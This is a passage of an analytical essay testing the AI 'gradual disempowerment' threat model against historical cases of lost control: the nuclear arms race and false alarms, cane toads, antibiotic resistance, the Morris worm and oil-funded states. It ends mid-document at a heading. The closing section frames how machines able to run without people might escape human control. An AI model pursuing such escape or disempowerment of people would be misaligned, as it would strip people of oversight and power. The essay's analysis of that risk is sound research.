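After interviewing nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi doubted the usual view that the bomb cannot be uninvented. They argue that designing a bomb requires tacit knowledge as well as the physics in textbooks. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If governments stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the textbooks would survive, but the people with that skill would die and their successors would have to work much of it out again.

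The history gives this some support. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), report that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full backing, still took four years to copy it. The British took longer to build a bomb than the original project had, although several of them had worked on that project.

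But much of the Soviet delay came from having to make plutonium in a country ruined by war, which skill in bomb design could not have avoided. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that somebody willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, and that later builders would benefit from knowing it can be done. Forgetting how to build nuclear weapons would therefore delay new ones but not rule them out permanently. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a 2023 paper, extends the idea from skills to the system of factories, materials and institutions that a country would have to take apart.

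The weapons also decay. Most modern warheads use tritium, half of which decays in about twelve years, so an unmaintained arsenal would gradually stop working as designed.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because software for simulating one had somehow got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

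The next failure was in a computer chip worth less than a dollar. The warning centre in Colorado continually sent test messages reporting zero missiles detected. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and displays elsewhere showed 2 missiles, then 220, then other inconsistent numbers. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had again detected no missiles.

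The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. Petrov stopped a false report from reaching his commanders as a real one, but he could not have launched anything himself, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war.

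### Who could give the order?

In each of these cases a person, not the warning system, would have had to decide to fire a missile, though that person did not always have to be the president. In the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him, and his successors kept versions of the arrangement. SAC's historians noted that an attack would probably wreck the communications that the more flexible plan of 1962 depended on. Burr explains that commanders with authority delegated in advance would then have had to improvise with whatever weapons they had. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its weapons with locks that open only with a code, but its missile submarines went without them for decades.

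The Soviet Union went further towards automation. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in about 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the leadership. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, and from writers who talked to him, such as the analyst Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. In their accounts, the leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, and its sensors would detect signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, tremors and radiation. If the sensors detected such signs and contact with the leaders had been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting the order to fire to the surviving missiles.

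Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter with no officers in the bunker, and Yarynich said that the leadership rejected it. Other former officials described the system as more automatic than he did, and no one outside Russia can check. Yarynich also argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who was sure that someone would retaliate could wait to see whether an alarm was real. That may be so, but the officers in the bunker would have had to rely almost entirely on the sensors. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, now describes growing uncertainty about how far governments are building artificial intelligence into their nuclear command systems.

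### Sagan's argument and the reply to it

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, went through the records of American nuclear operations for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more close calls than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. The alarm he set off rang the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed fighters were about to take off when an officer stopped them.

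Sagan argued that organisations are bad at learning from close calls because the people who know about them have reasons to keep quiet. Officers fear for their careers, and commands want to look competent. Sagan reports that during the Cuban missile crisis, officers at a missile base in Montana rigged their equipment so that they could launch without outside help, and that someone altered the evidence when investigators came. Safety measures can also cause new dangers. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling near its warning radar in Greenland so that the crew could report whether the base had been attacked. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with the bomber and the base at the same time, as it would have in an attack.

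However, people caught every one of these alarms. The sensors were separate enough to contradict one another, and officers compared them. After 1979, the Air Force also built a separate site for testing software so that a test could not appear on the live system again.

The fact that no alarm has led to nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. There were four serious alarms between 1979 and 1983, counting both in June 1980. If each had had a 20 percent chance of leading to war, there would still have been a 41 percent chance of getting through all four (0.8^4). So we can't tell from the record whether the system was very safe or quite dangerous.

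People do not always catch errors. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's advanced computer system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting small boats at the time, believed it was diving towards them. A less computerised ship nearby identified the airliner correctly. MacKenzie suggests that computers have a fairly good safety record partly because engineers distrust them and build in backups, and that too much confidence could make that record worse.

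Nuclear weapons came closest to going off when frightened people with false information had a few minutes to decide whether to use them. There is no good evidence that the weapons ever came close to going off without a human decision.

### The controls that worked

Governments have controlled some parts of the nuclear problem. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. France and China kept testing in the air for some years, but China's last such test was in 1980. A 1996 treaty banning all tests has never come into force, but only North Korea tested a weapon in the quarter century after 1998.

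Kennedy said in 1963 that he feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Most countries able to build nuclear weapons have not done so, which counts against Barnett and colleagues' use of these weapons to show that nobody forgoes a decisive advantage. Some of these countries, such as Germany and Japan, rely instead on American protection, which partly substitutes for having their own weapons.

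The number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen by about 83 percent since 1986. An American–Soviet treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, and later agreements limited long-range weapons. In 1991 both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Arms control explains only part of the decline. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues note that most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Japan's gunsmiths had similarly stopped improving their guns once the fighting was over. The treaties on long-range weapons limited how many each side could deploy, but they did not require anyone to destroy a warhead, as Kristensen and Norris (2013) note in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*.

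### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments had stopped exchanging data on their forces in 2023, which left each less able to check on the other.

Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Trump turned him down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament. The American government wanted an agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have started "yesterday", according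 to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks. The Arms Control Association replies that their countries, with Britain and France, said much the same in 2022, and that the five have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. No negotiations on new limits have begun.

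The number of usable weapons was rising before the treaty lapsed. During 2025 the world's total fell by 144, but the number available to the armed forces rose by 141, to 9,745, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, SIPRI expects that new warheads will soon outnumber those being dismantled. These counts are from the start of 2026, so they cannot show the effect of the treaty's end.

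By the four tests, people lost collective control of the arms race for about thirty years, then regained much of it. Nobody chose a world with 70,000 warheads. Many voters wanted their country to stay ahead, but presidents, scientists and protesters tried to restrain the build-up, with little success until the mid-1980s. The arms race comes closer than any of the earlier cases to a process that even rulers could not stop, although they made it harder to stop by approving so much of it. The race would have ended at any time if the people who built, guarded and paid for the weapons had stopped, but neither side dared to stop first.

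## Animals, bacteria and programs that spread without human help

Some things people have made, bred or released can reproduce on their own. They are the most likely cases of literal escape, in which a process continues after everyone has stopped taking part. A nuclear arsenal, a power grid or a car factory, by contrast, would slowly stop working if people stopped maintaining it.

### Cane toads in Queensland

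In the early 1930s beetles were destroying sugar cane in Queensland. An Australian scientist heard at a conference in Puerto Rico that the cane toad, a large poisonous species from Central and South America, had reduced the number of similar beetles on the island. In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at Queensland's sugar research bureau, caught 102 cane toads in Hawaii and took them home. According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, 101 survived the journey, and they bred so quickly that the bureau released 2,400 toads near Cairns on 19 August. More releases soon followed.

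The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* notes that nobody had studied what the toads might do to other wildlife. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that they could become as great a pest as the rabbit. Other scientists called his views "decidedly pessimistic", according to an opinion article from the broadcaster SBS. The federal government banned further releases in late 1935 but lifted the ban the next year.

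Froggatt's critics had some reason for optimism. Ten years earlier, Australia had released a South American moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun a huge area of farmland. The moth spread by itself and destroyed most of the cactus. It did what people wanted, so it did not escape human control in any useful sense.

The toads failed to control the beetles, but they ate many other small animals and poisoned predators that tried to eat them. The toads reached Kakadu National Park, about 1,500 kilometres from Cairns, in March 2001, according to the fact sheet *The Cane Toad*. *Cane Toads on Cowpats* reports that they had spread across about a quarter of Australia by 2012. They have advanced up to 55 kilometres a year, and a female can lay 30,000 eggs at a time, according to *Differences in morphology and in composition and release of parotoid gland secretion*.

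*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (2021) found that the toads also spread faster as the invasion went on. One likely reason is that the toads that travel farthest breed with each other at the front of the invasion, and their offspring inherit the traits that made their parents fast.

### Why catching toads is not enough

Suppose the toads around a lake would increase tenfold in a year if left alone. Volunteers who catch 90 percent of them every year only keep the number steady. If they catch 80 percent, the number still doubles each year, and if they catch 95 percent, it halves. But if the volunteers stop after five years of catching 95 percent, the remaining toads can make up the loss in about eighteen months. Warheads do not reproduce, so when governments dismantle half of them, the number does not grow back on its own.

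*Herping the African Continent* reports that people in Cape Town removed more than 5,000 guttural toads and thousands of eggs and tadpoles between 2010 and 2015, but the species kept spreading. In northern Australia, volunteers have caught hundreds of thousands of cane toads, but the species still crossed into Western Australia in 2009. Queensland's main biosecurity law does not class the cane toad as a prohibited or restricted animal, according to the Queensland Government's *Cane toad*.

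It may still be possible to stop the toads from spreading further west. In dry country they rely partly on water that farmers provide for cattle, and biologists have proposed closing off that water in a narrow strip of desert coast that the toads would have to cross. This might protect the land beyond the strip, but it would not remove the toads from land they already occupy.

The cane toad escaped human control by all four tests. Officials released it deliberately, but nobody decided that it should spread across a quarter of Australia. Very few people want it there, attempts to remove it have failed, and it would keep breeding even if everyone left the country.

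### How bacteria become resistant

Resistance to antibiotics spreads by natural selection. Suppose a patient has a billion bacteria in an infected wound, and 100 of them carry a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic. Before treatment those 100 have no advantage, and they may grow slightly more slowly than the rest. The drug then kills nearly all the others, which leaves the survivors with little competition for food. If they double every hour, they can number a billion again in about a day. The patient's immune system often kills them first, but if it fails, the drug will no longer work.

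Bacteria that survive an antibiotic can then infect other people. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes to nearby bacteria, sometimes of another species. A harmless gut bacterium can therefore become resistant during treatment for a sore throat and later pass the gene to a dangerous one.

The danger of antibiotic resistance was known almost from the start. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) imagined a man who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little to kill the bacteria. The bacteria become resistant and infect his wife, who dies because penicillin cannot cure her. "If you use penicillin, use enough," Fleming concluded. Doctors now worry at least as much about people who take antibiotics they do not need, and about farmers who give them to healthy animals. Collingridge thought that people usually learn about a technology's harm too late to change it easily,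 but Fleming gave his warning before most of the world had penicillin.

### How many people die

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest global estimate of deaths from resistance. It estimates that 4.71 million people died of resistant infections in 2021, including 1.14 million who would have lived if the usual drugs had worked against their infections. World Health Organization (WHO) officials were still using these estimates in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), which wrongly treats the 1.14 million deaths as separate from the 4.71 million.

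Naghavi and colleagues give a range of 1.00 to 1.28 million for the smaller figure, but the true uncertainty is probably greater. Many poor countries have few laboratories that can test for resistance, so the researchers filled large gaps with statistical models. A newer study followed 9,496 patients with severe infections in 41 Asian hospitals. It found that resistance accounted for 19.8 percent of deaths from those infections, whereas earlier modelling had implied 10.5 percent, according to Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*. The study covered only two kinds of infection that people catch in hospital, so it does not mean that the global total should double.

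The trend in deaths from resistance is less alarming than the total. Between 1990 and 2021, these deaths fell by more than half among children under five, largely because vaccines and cleaner water prevented infections, but rose by more than 80 percent among people aged 70 and over. Naghavi and colleagues expect 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050, but attribute most of the increase to a larger and older population. They expect the risk at any given age to fall slightly.

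### Where resistance faded and where it stayed

Resistance often makes bacteria reproduce less, so it can become less common when people stop using the drug. Suppose resistant bacteria outnumber the others by three to one but leave 1 percent fewer descendants in each generation. After 500 generations, they will make up only about 2 percent of the total. If resistance doesn't reduce their reproduction, their share will not fall.

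Bacteria in Danish chickens are one of the best examples of antibiotic resistance being reversed. Farmers fed the chickens avoparcin, an antibiotic that made them grow faster. It is chemically similar to vancomycin, one of the few drugs that could treat some dangerous hospital infections, and bacteria that resist one usually resist the other. Denmark banned avoparcin in May 1995. Pennings (2026) reports in *Drug resistance reversal* that about 75 percent of samples of the gut bacterium *Enterococcus faecium* from Danish chickens were resistant at first. This fell to 40 percent the next year, 20 percent the year after, and eventually between 0 and 5 percent.

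In Danish pigs the same ban had no clear effect for several years. Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues (2007), in *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*, explain that the pigs' bacteria carried resistance to avoparcin and to another growth promoter, tylosin, on the same piece of DNA. As long as farmers used tylosin, bacteria that resisted both drugs had an advantage. Resistance began to fall in 1999, after farmers cut back on tylosin too.

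Even in chickens, the resistant bacteria became rare but did not disappear. A more sensitive test still found them in 47 percent of chicken droppings fifteen years after Europe banned avoparcin, according to *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*. They would probably multiply again if farmers went back to using the drug.

Pennings lists other successes. In China, resistance to the antibiotic colistin in bacteria from pigs fell from nearly 50 percent in 2015 to below 5 percent in 2018, though it had started falling before the 2017 ban. Malaria parasites in much of southern Africa lost their resistance to chloroquine after governments stopped using it.

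She deliberately chose successes but also describes some failures. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulfonamides, an older group of drugs, by 98 percent during the 1990s, but resistance in the gut bacterium *E. coli* did not fall. Resistance may no longer have put the bacteria at a disadvantage. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* describes an experiment in which Schrag and Perrot grew resistant *E. coli* without the drug it resisted, expecting resistance to fade. The bacteria instead acquired further mutations that made up for the disadvantage of resistance, and they stayed resistant.

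Using fewer antibiotics would therefore help, but perhaps not by much. Singer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* that 10 percent less use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, or about 3 percent of the 2021 total. They inferred this from differences between countries and years, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Many people in poor countries die because they cannot get antibiotics, so a general cut could cause deaths.

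Governments have not tried very hard, either. Nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan against resistance, but only 42 told the WHO in 2026 that they had funded, carried out and monitored theirs, according to The Straits Times.

Antibiotic resistance is a partial loss of control under the four tests. Nobody chose it or wants it, and attempts to correct it have sometimes worked. The bacteria reproduce without human help, and some would stay resistant for a long time even if people stopped using antibiotics. But people keep giving resistant bacteria an advantage by using these drugs, and they can remove that advantage by using less of them where resistance otherwise makes bacteria less fit.

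### The Morris worm

A worm is a computer program that copies itself from one machine to another. In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, wrote one to show how poor computer network security was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he meant it to spread widely without attracting attention or interfering with anyone's work. He released it on 2 November.

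Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would copy itself onto machines that already had it. Copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress. That was about a tenth of the machines then on the internet. The figure is rough because it came from a single estimate of the share of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's machines that were infected, according to the website Make Tech Easier.

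University programmers analyzed the worm and sent out fixes, and most sites had removed it within two days. It did no permanent damage, but dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to help sites respond to such emergencies. In 1990, response teams from several countries formed an association to share warnings.

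The worm passed the fourth test only briefly. It spread without anyone's cooperation, and its author could not call it back, but it ran on machines that people powered and could switch off. Attempts to correct it worked, so the loss of control did not last. Later worms have survived longer on machines that nobody repairs. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers more than ten years later.

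### Why reproduction is a separate way to lose control

Car dependence and the arms race lasted because people had reasons to keep them going, so governments could weaken them by changing those reasons. The Tokugawa shogunate could likewise pay gunsmiths whether or not they made guns. Toads don't respond to such incentives, so people have to find and remove them or cut off something the toads need.

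People can sometimes eradicate something that reproduces without their consent. Health workers had eradicated smallpox by 1980. It infected only humans, it left visible marks on the skin, and a vaccine gave long-lasting protection, a combination of weaknesses that the cane toad lacks.

Bacteria are harder to control than Morris's worm because they vary. The copies of the worm were essentially alike, so a repair that worked against one worked against all of them. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves behind the ones it cannot kill, which makes the next attempt at treatment harder. Dutch planners did not have this problem when they put bends in their streets.

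Most of the entrenched systems in earlier cases fail the fourth test because they would stop if people walked away. The toads pass it, which shows that some things people start can continue without them. But none of these three cases ran an economy, a state or a culture. Nor did any of them take over the work that makes people necessary to one another, which gradual disempowerment would require. Australians lost control of the cane toad but kept control of their parliament and sugar industry, and growers later used insecticides against the beetles.

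## Oil-funded states: what happens when governments need citizens less

Gradual disempowerment would begin with governments needing their people less. Oil created something close to an experiment on this in the twentieth century. Some governments began to earn so much from oil that they hardly had to tax their citizens, and producing the oil took only a few workers. If implicit alignment is strong, these governments should have become less answerable to their people than similar governments without oil.

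### How oil money could weaken accountability

Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Rent here means income far above the cost of production, which oil can earn when it is cheap to pump. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in a 1987 book, *The Rentier State*. By Beblawi's definition, foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people work to generate it, while the rest help distribute or spend it.

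Suppose a government needs $10 billion a year and raises it by taxing $40 billion of its citizens' income at 25 percent. A general strike that halves their income costs the government half its budget. If $9 billion comes from oil and only $1 billion from taxes, the same strike costs it 5 percent.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways oil money may hinder democracy. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask what the government does with it. Rulers can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and can keep business owners and civic groups dependent on state favours so that no independent opposition forms. They can also pay for more soldiers and police. A country can also get rich from oil without the schooling and skilled work that elsewhere made people better at organising and harder to ignore.

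Needing citizens less explains only part of what happens in oil states. A king who found gold under his palace could buy loyalty and hire guards even if he still needed every farmer in the country. Evidence from oil states therefore combines the effects of needing citizens less and having much more money to spend on controlling them.

Some specialists also doubt the first step. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not ask for democracy.

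### Ross's comparison and the objection to it

Ross scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997. He then checked whether oil exports, as a share of a country's economy, helped predict the country's democracy score five years later. He allowed for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

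A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming needs many workers and the money goes mostly to private growers.

The evidence for why this happened was weaker. When Ross added the share of government revenue that came from ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Adding government spending shrank it by 7 percent, and adding military spending by 6 percent. These measures are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one.

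A more serious weakness, reported in a footnote, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with its own past. Oil countries may therefore have differed from the others for some older reason, such as weak institutions that predated oil drilling.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800 up to 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their main statistical model, covering 163 countries, linked more oil income to slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

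### Before and after nationalisation

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) used Haber and Menaldo's data to argue that Haber and Menaldo had averaged together two different periods. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments seized the companies' local assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One estimate puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974.

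Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70 percent for countries without oil and 1.56 percent for countries with it. At those rates, a country without oil would have a 53 percent chance of becoming democratic within twenty years, compared with 27 percent for a country with oil. Among the largest producers, the yearly rate was 0.74 percent.

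Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in the comparison of 53 countries. Many of those countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized more. Looking only at the oil countries would therefore make oil seem harmless.

This is a better test than Ross's first one because it compares each country with itself over time and still finds an effect. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In one version, a large rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change in the oil industry is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains perhaps 4.5 percent of the variation over time in the scores of oil-rich dictatorships. They think the new revenue helped dictators withstand the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but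 say they cannot prove it.

The result is also ambiguous for implicit alignment. Nationalisation changed who received the oil money, but not how many people it took to pump the oil. The industry needed ordinary citizens no more in 1965 than in 1985. The clearest change was in how much money their rulers controlled.

Later research has not settled the dispute. Many countries publish incomplete statistics, and ordinary methods drop those countries or years. Lall (2017) instead filled the gaps with several sets of plausible values and found that the results supported Andersen and Ross. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates how democratic individual countries would have been without oil, and finds that democracy was about 8 percent lower on average after discoveries peaked. Gabon, which went through political reforms at that point, was an exception.

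Other work finds that the effect depends heavily on the region. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) reports substantial evidence against a general curse and traces the apparent worldwide pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. Research by Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Dunning argues that rich Latin Americans feared democracy because poor voters might tax them, and that oil eased that fear by giving the government other money to spend.

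Oil probably helped dictators stay in power after the 1970s, though not everywhere. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no effect, on average, on countries that were already democracies.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, more than fifty years after it gave all adults the vote. It remained a democracy, as Ross's model would suggest, because the model predicts that oil does much less harm to democracy in rich countries. In the model, a new field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

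Norway's government never became able to ignore its taxpayers. It saves most of its oil income in a fund that invests abroad, and it still taxes wages and sales heavily. Voters and parties made those choices through institutions that were older than the oil. Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can handle a great deal of oil money, but it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that stopped collecting taxes.

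Ruling families already governed the Gulf states before oil, often with British protection, so oil did not end democracy there, and the monarchies' survival may owe more to that history than to oil. Ross tested this by adding a separate term to his model for the seven countries of the Arabian Peninsula. Being on the peninsula was then associated with a democracy score 3.7 points lower, and the reduction associated with oil reliance at Kuwait's level shrank from 1.5 points to about 0.6. The model can only roughly separate the two effects, because the countries on the peninsula are also the ones with the most oil.

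Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on merchants for revenue, and the merchants could expect them to listen. Jill Crystal, whom Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Yet Kuwait, which relied on oil more than almost any other country, also had an elected parliament from 1963 that questioned ministers and blocked laws. Emirs suspended it for years at a time, most recently in May 2024, and oil meant they could do so without losing much revenue.

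### Did rulers trade votes for soldiers?

If needing people less makes governments less accountable, needing them more should have the opposite effect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud went further and described liberal democracy as an aberration that this need produced.

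Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that European rulers needed men, money and supplies for war, and had to bargain with the people who could provide them. Rulers often granted parliaments and legal rights in return. But he also described states that took what they needed by force. Dutch merchants could hide or move their money, so their rulers had to negotiate. Russian rulers needed their peasants at least as much as Dutch rulers needed merchants, but they got soldiers and grain by helping landlords tie the peasants to the land as serfs.

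The link between conscription and the vote is just as uneven. Britain began conscription in 1916, when about two in five men could not vote, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men and many women. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue from cases like these that ordinary people gained political power when rulers needed them to fight.

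Rulers who needed soldiers, however, often resisted extending the vote for decades. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814 but kept a voting system weighted towards rich taxpayers until 1918. Russia introduced it in 1874 but had no national parliament until 1906, after a revolution. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) concludes that poorer men mostly won the vote by threatening revolt. Military service could strengthen that threat by giving men weapons and training.

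### Schools that taught obedience

Kulveit and colleagues describe universal schooling as a necessary response to the state's dependence on its citizens, citing Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022). Paglayan did find that rulers built schools with the masses in mind, but their aim was to raise people who would not rebel.

Paglayan collected primary school enrolment figures for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1828 to 2015, and compared countries that had civil wars with those that had not. In non-democracies, an average of 20 percent of children were enrolled just before the war. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison countries. Paglayan acknowledges that something other than war might have caused part of this difference, so she also looked closely at Chile.

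Rebels in Atacama, a northern mining province, nearly defeated the Chilean government in 1859. President Manuel Montt had barely mentioned primary schools in his previous two annual speeches to Congress, but a month after the war he told Congress that teaching the masses proper behaviour was its most urgent task. Congress passed a national schools law in 1860, and the government then opened schools much faster in Atacama than elsewhere. One of the government's textbooks taught children that "if you are a subject, you must obey and behave well".

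The government was probably not trying to please the rebels, who had wanted the Church kept out of public affairs but got strongly Catholic schools. A need for skilled miners does not explain the expansion of schooling either, because neighbouring Coquimbo, where the government had easily put down the rebels, had similar mines but no such expansion.

Paglayan accepts that state-led industrialisation helps to explain schooling in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, and that wars between states predict school reforms in nineteenth-century Europe. But Prussia expanded schooling before it industrialised, and England, which industrialised first, lagged behind in schooling. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2020) adds that state-controlled primary schooling emerged about a century before democracy, and that democratisation had little or no average effect on enrolment.

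Paglayan's work therefore supports only a weak version of Kulveit and colleagues' claim. The Chilean government depended on its citizens' obedience and paid for schools because it could no longer count on it. But it feared harm from its citizens more than it needed their help, and it used the schools to make them easier to rule. Schooling may still have helped people demand more later, as Kulveit and colleagues say it did in South Korea and Taiwan. Paglayan's work doesn't test this, because she studied rulers' motives rather than the results of schooling.

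### Whom oil states still need

No oil state has come close to running without people. In 1978 the Shah of Iran had a large army, paid for with oil money, but oil workers went on strike and exports almost stopped. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. A few tens of thousands of oil workers had more power over the state than millions of taxpayers might have had.

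Other rulers have reduced this risk by hiring foreigners. Bahrain recruits many of its police abroad, and when mass protests broke out in 2011, Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived to support the government, which crushed the protests. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. They cannot vote, and for decades their right to stay depended on their employers. Both economies would stop without them, but employers can send any one worker home and hire another.

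By the four tests, oil states are mostly cases of a few people controlling the many. Rulers chose to take over the oil and decided how to spend the money. Some of their subjects were content with the result, and others tried to change it and failed. But the system would still collapse if its soldiers, officials and migrant workers all left.

Implicit alignment, the tendency of governments to serve the people they need, looks real but weak. Oil money seems to have helped some dictators resist democracy, but it did not usually destroy existing democracies. Being needed has protected people best when they could also refuse to work, leave or fight back, and when rulers could not easily replace them. Russian serfs and migrant workers in the Gulf were as necessary as Norwegian voters, but gained very little from it.

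## What the record implies for the gradual-disempowerment argument

Writers on AI draw conflicting lessons from earlier technologies. Some conclude that people never controlled their future and so cannot lose control of it. Others conclude that societies push back before a technology goes too far. Still others conclude that machines able to run without people would escape human control more easily than any earlier technology. Each conclusion fits some cases much better than others.

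### Did people ever have control to lose?

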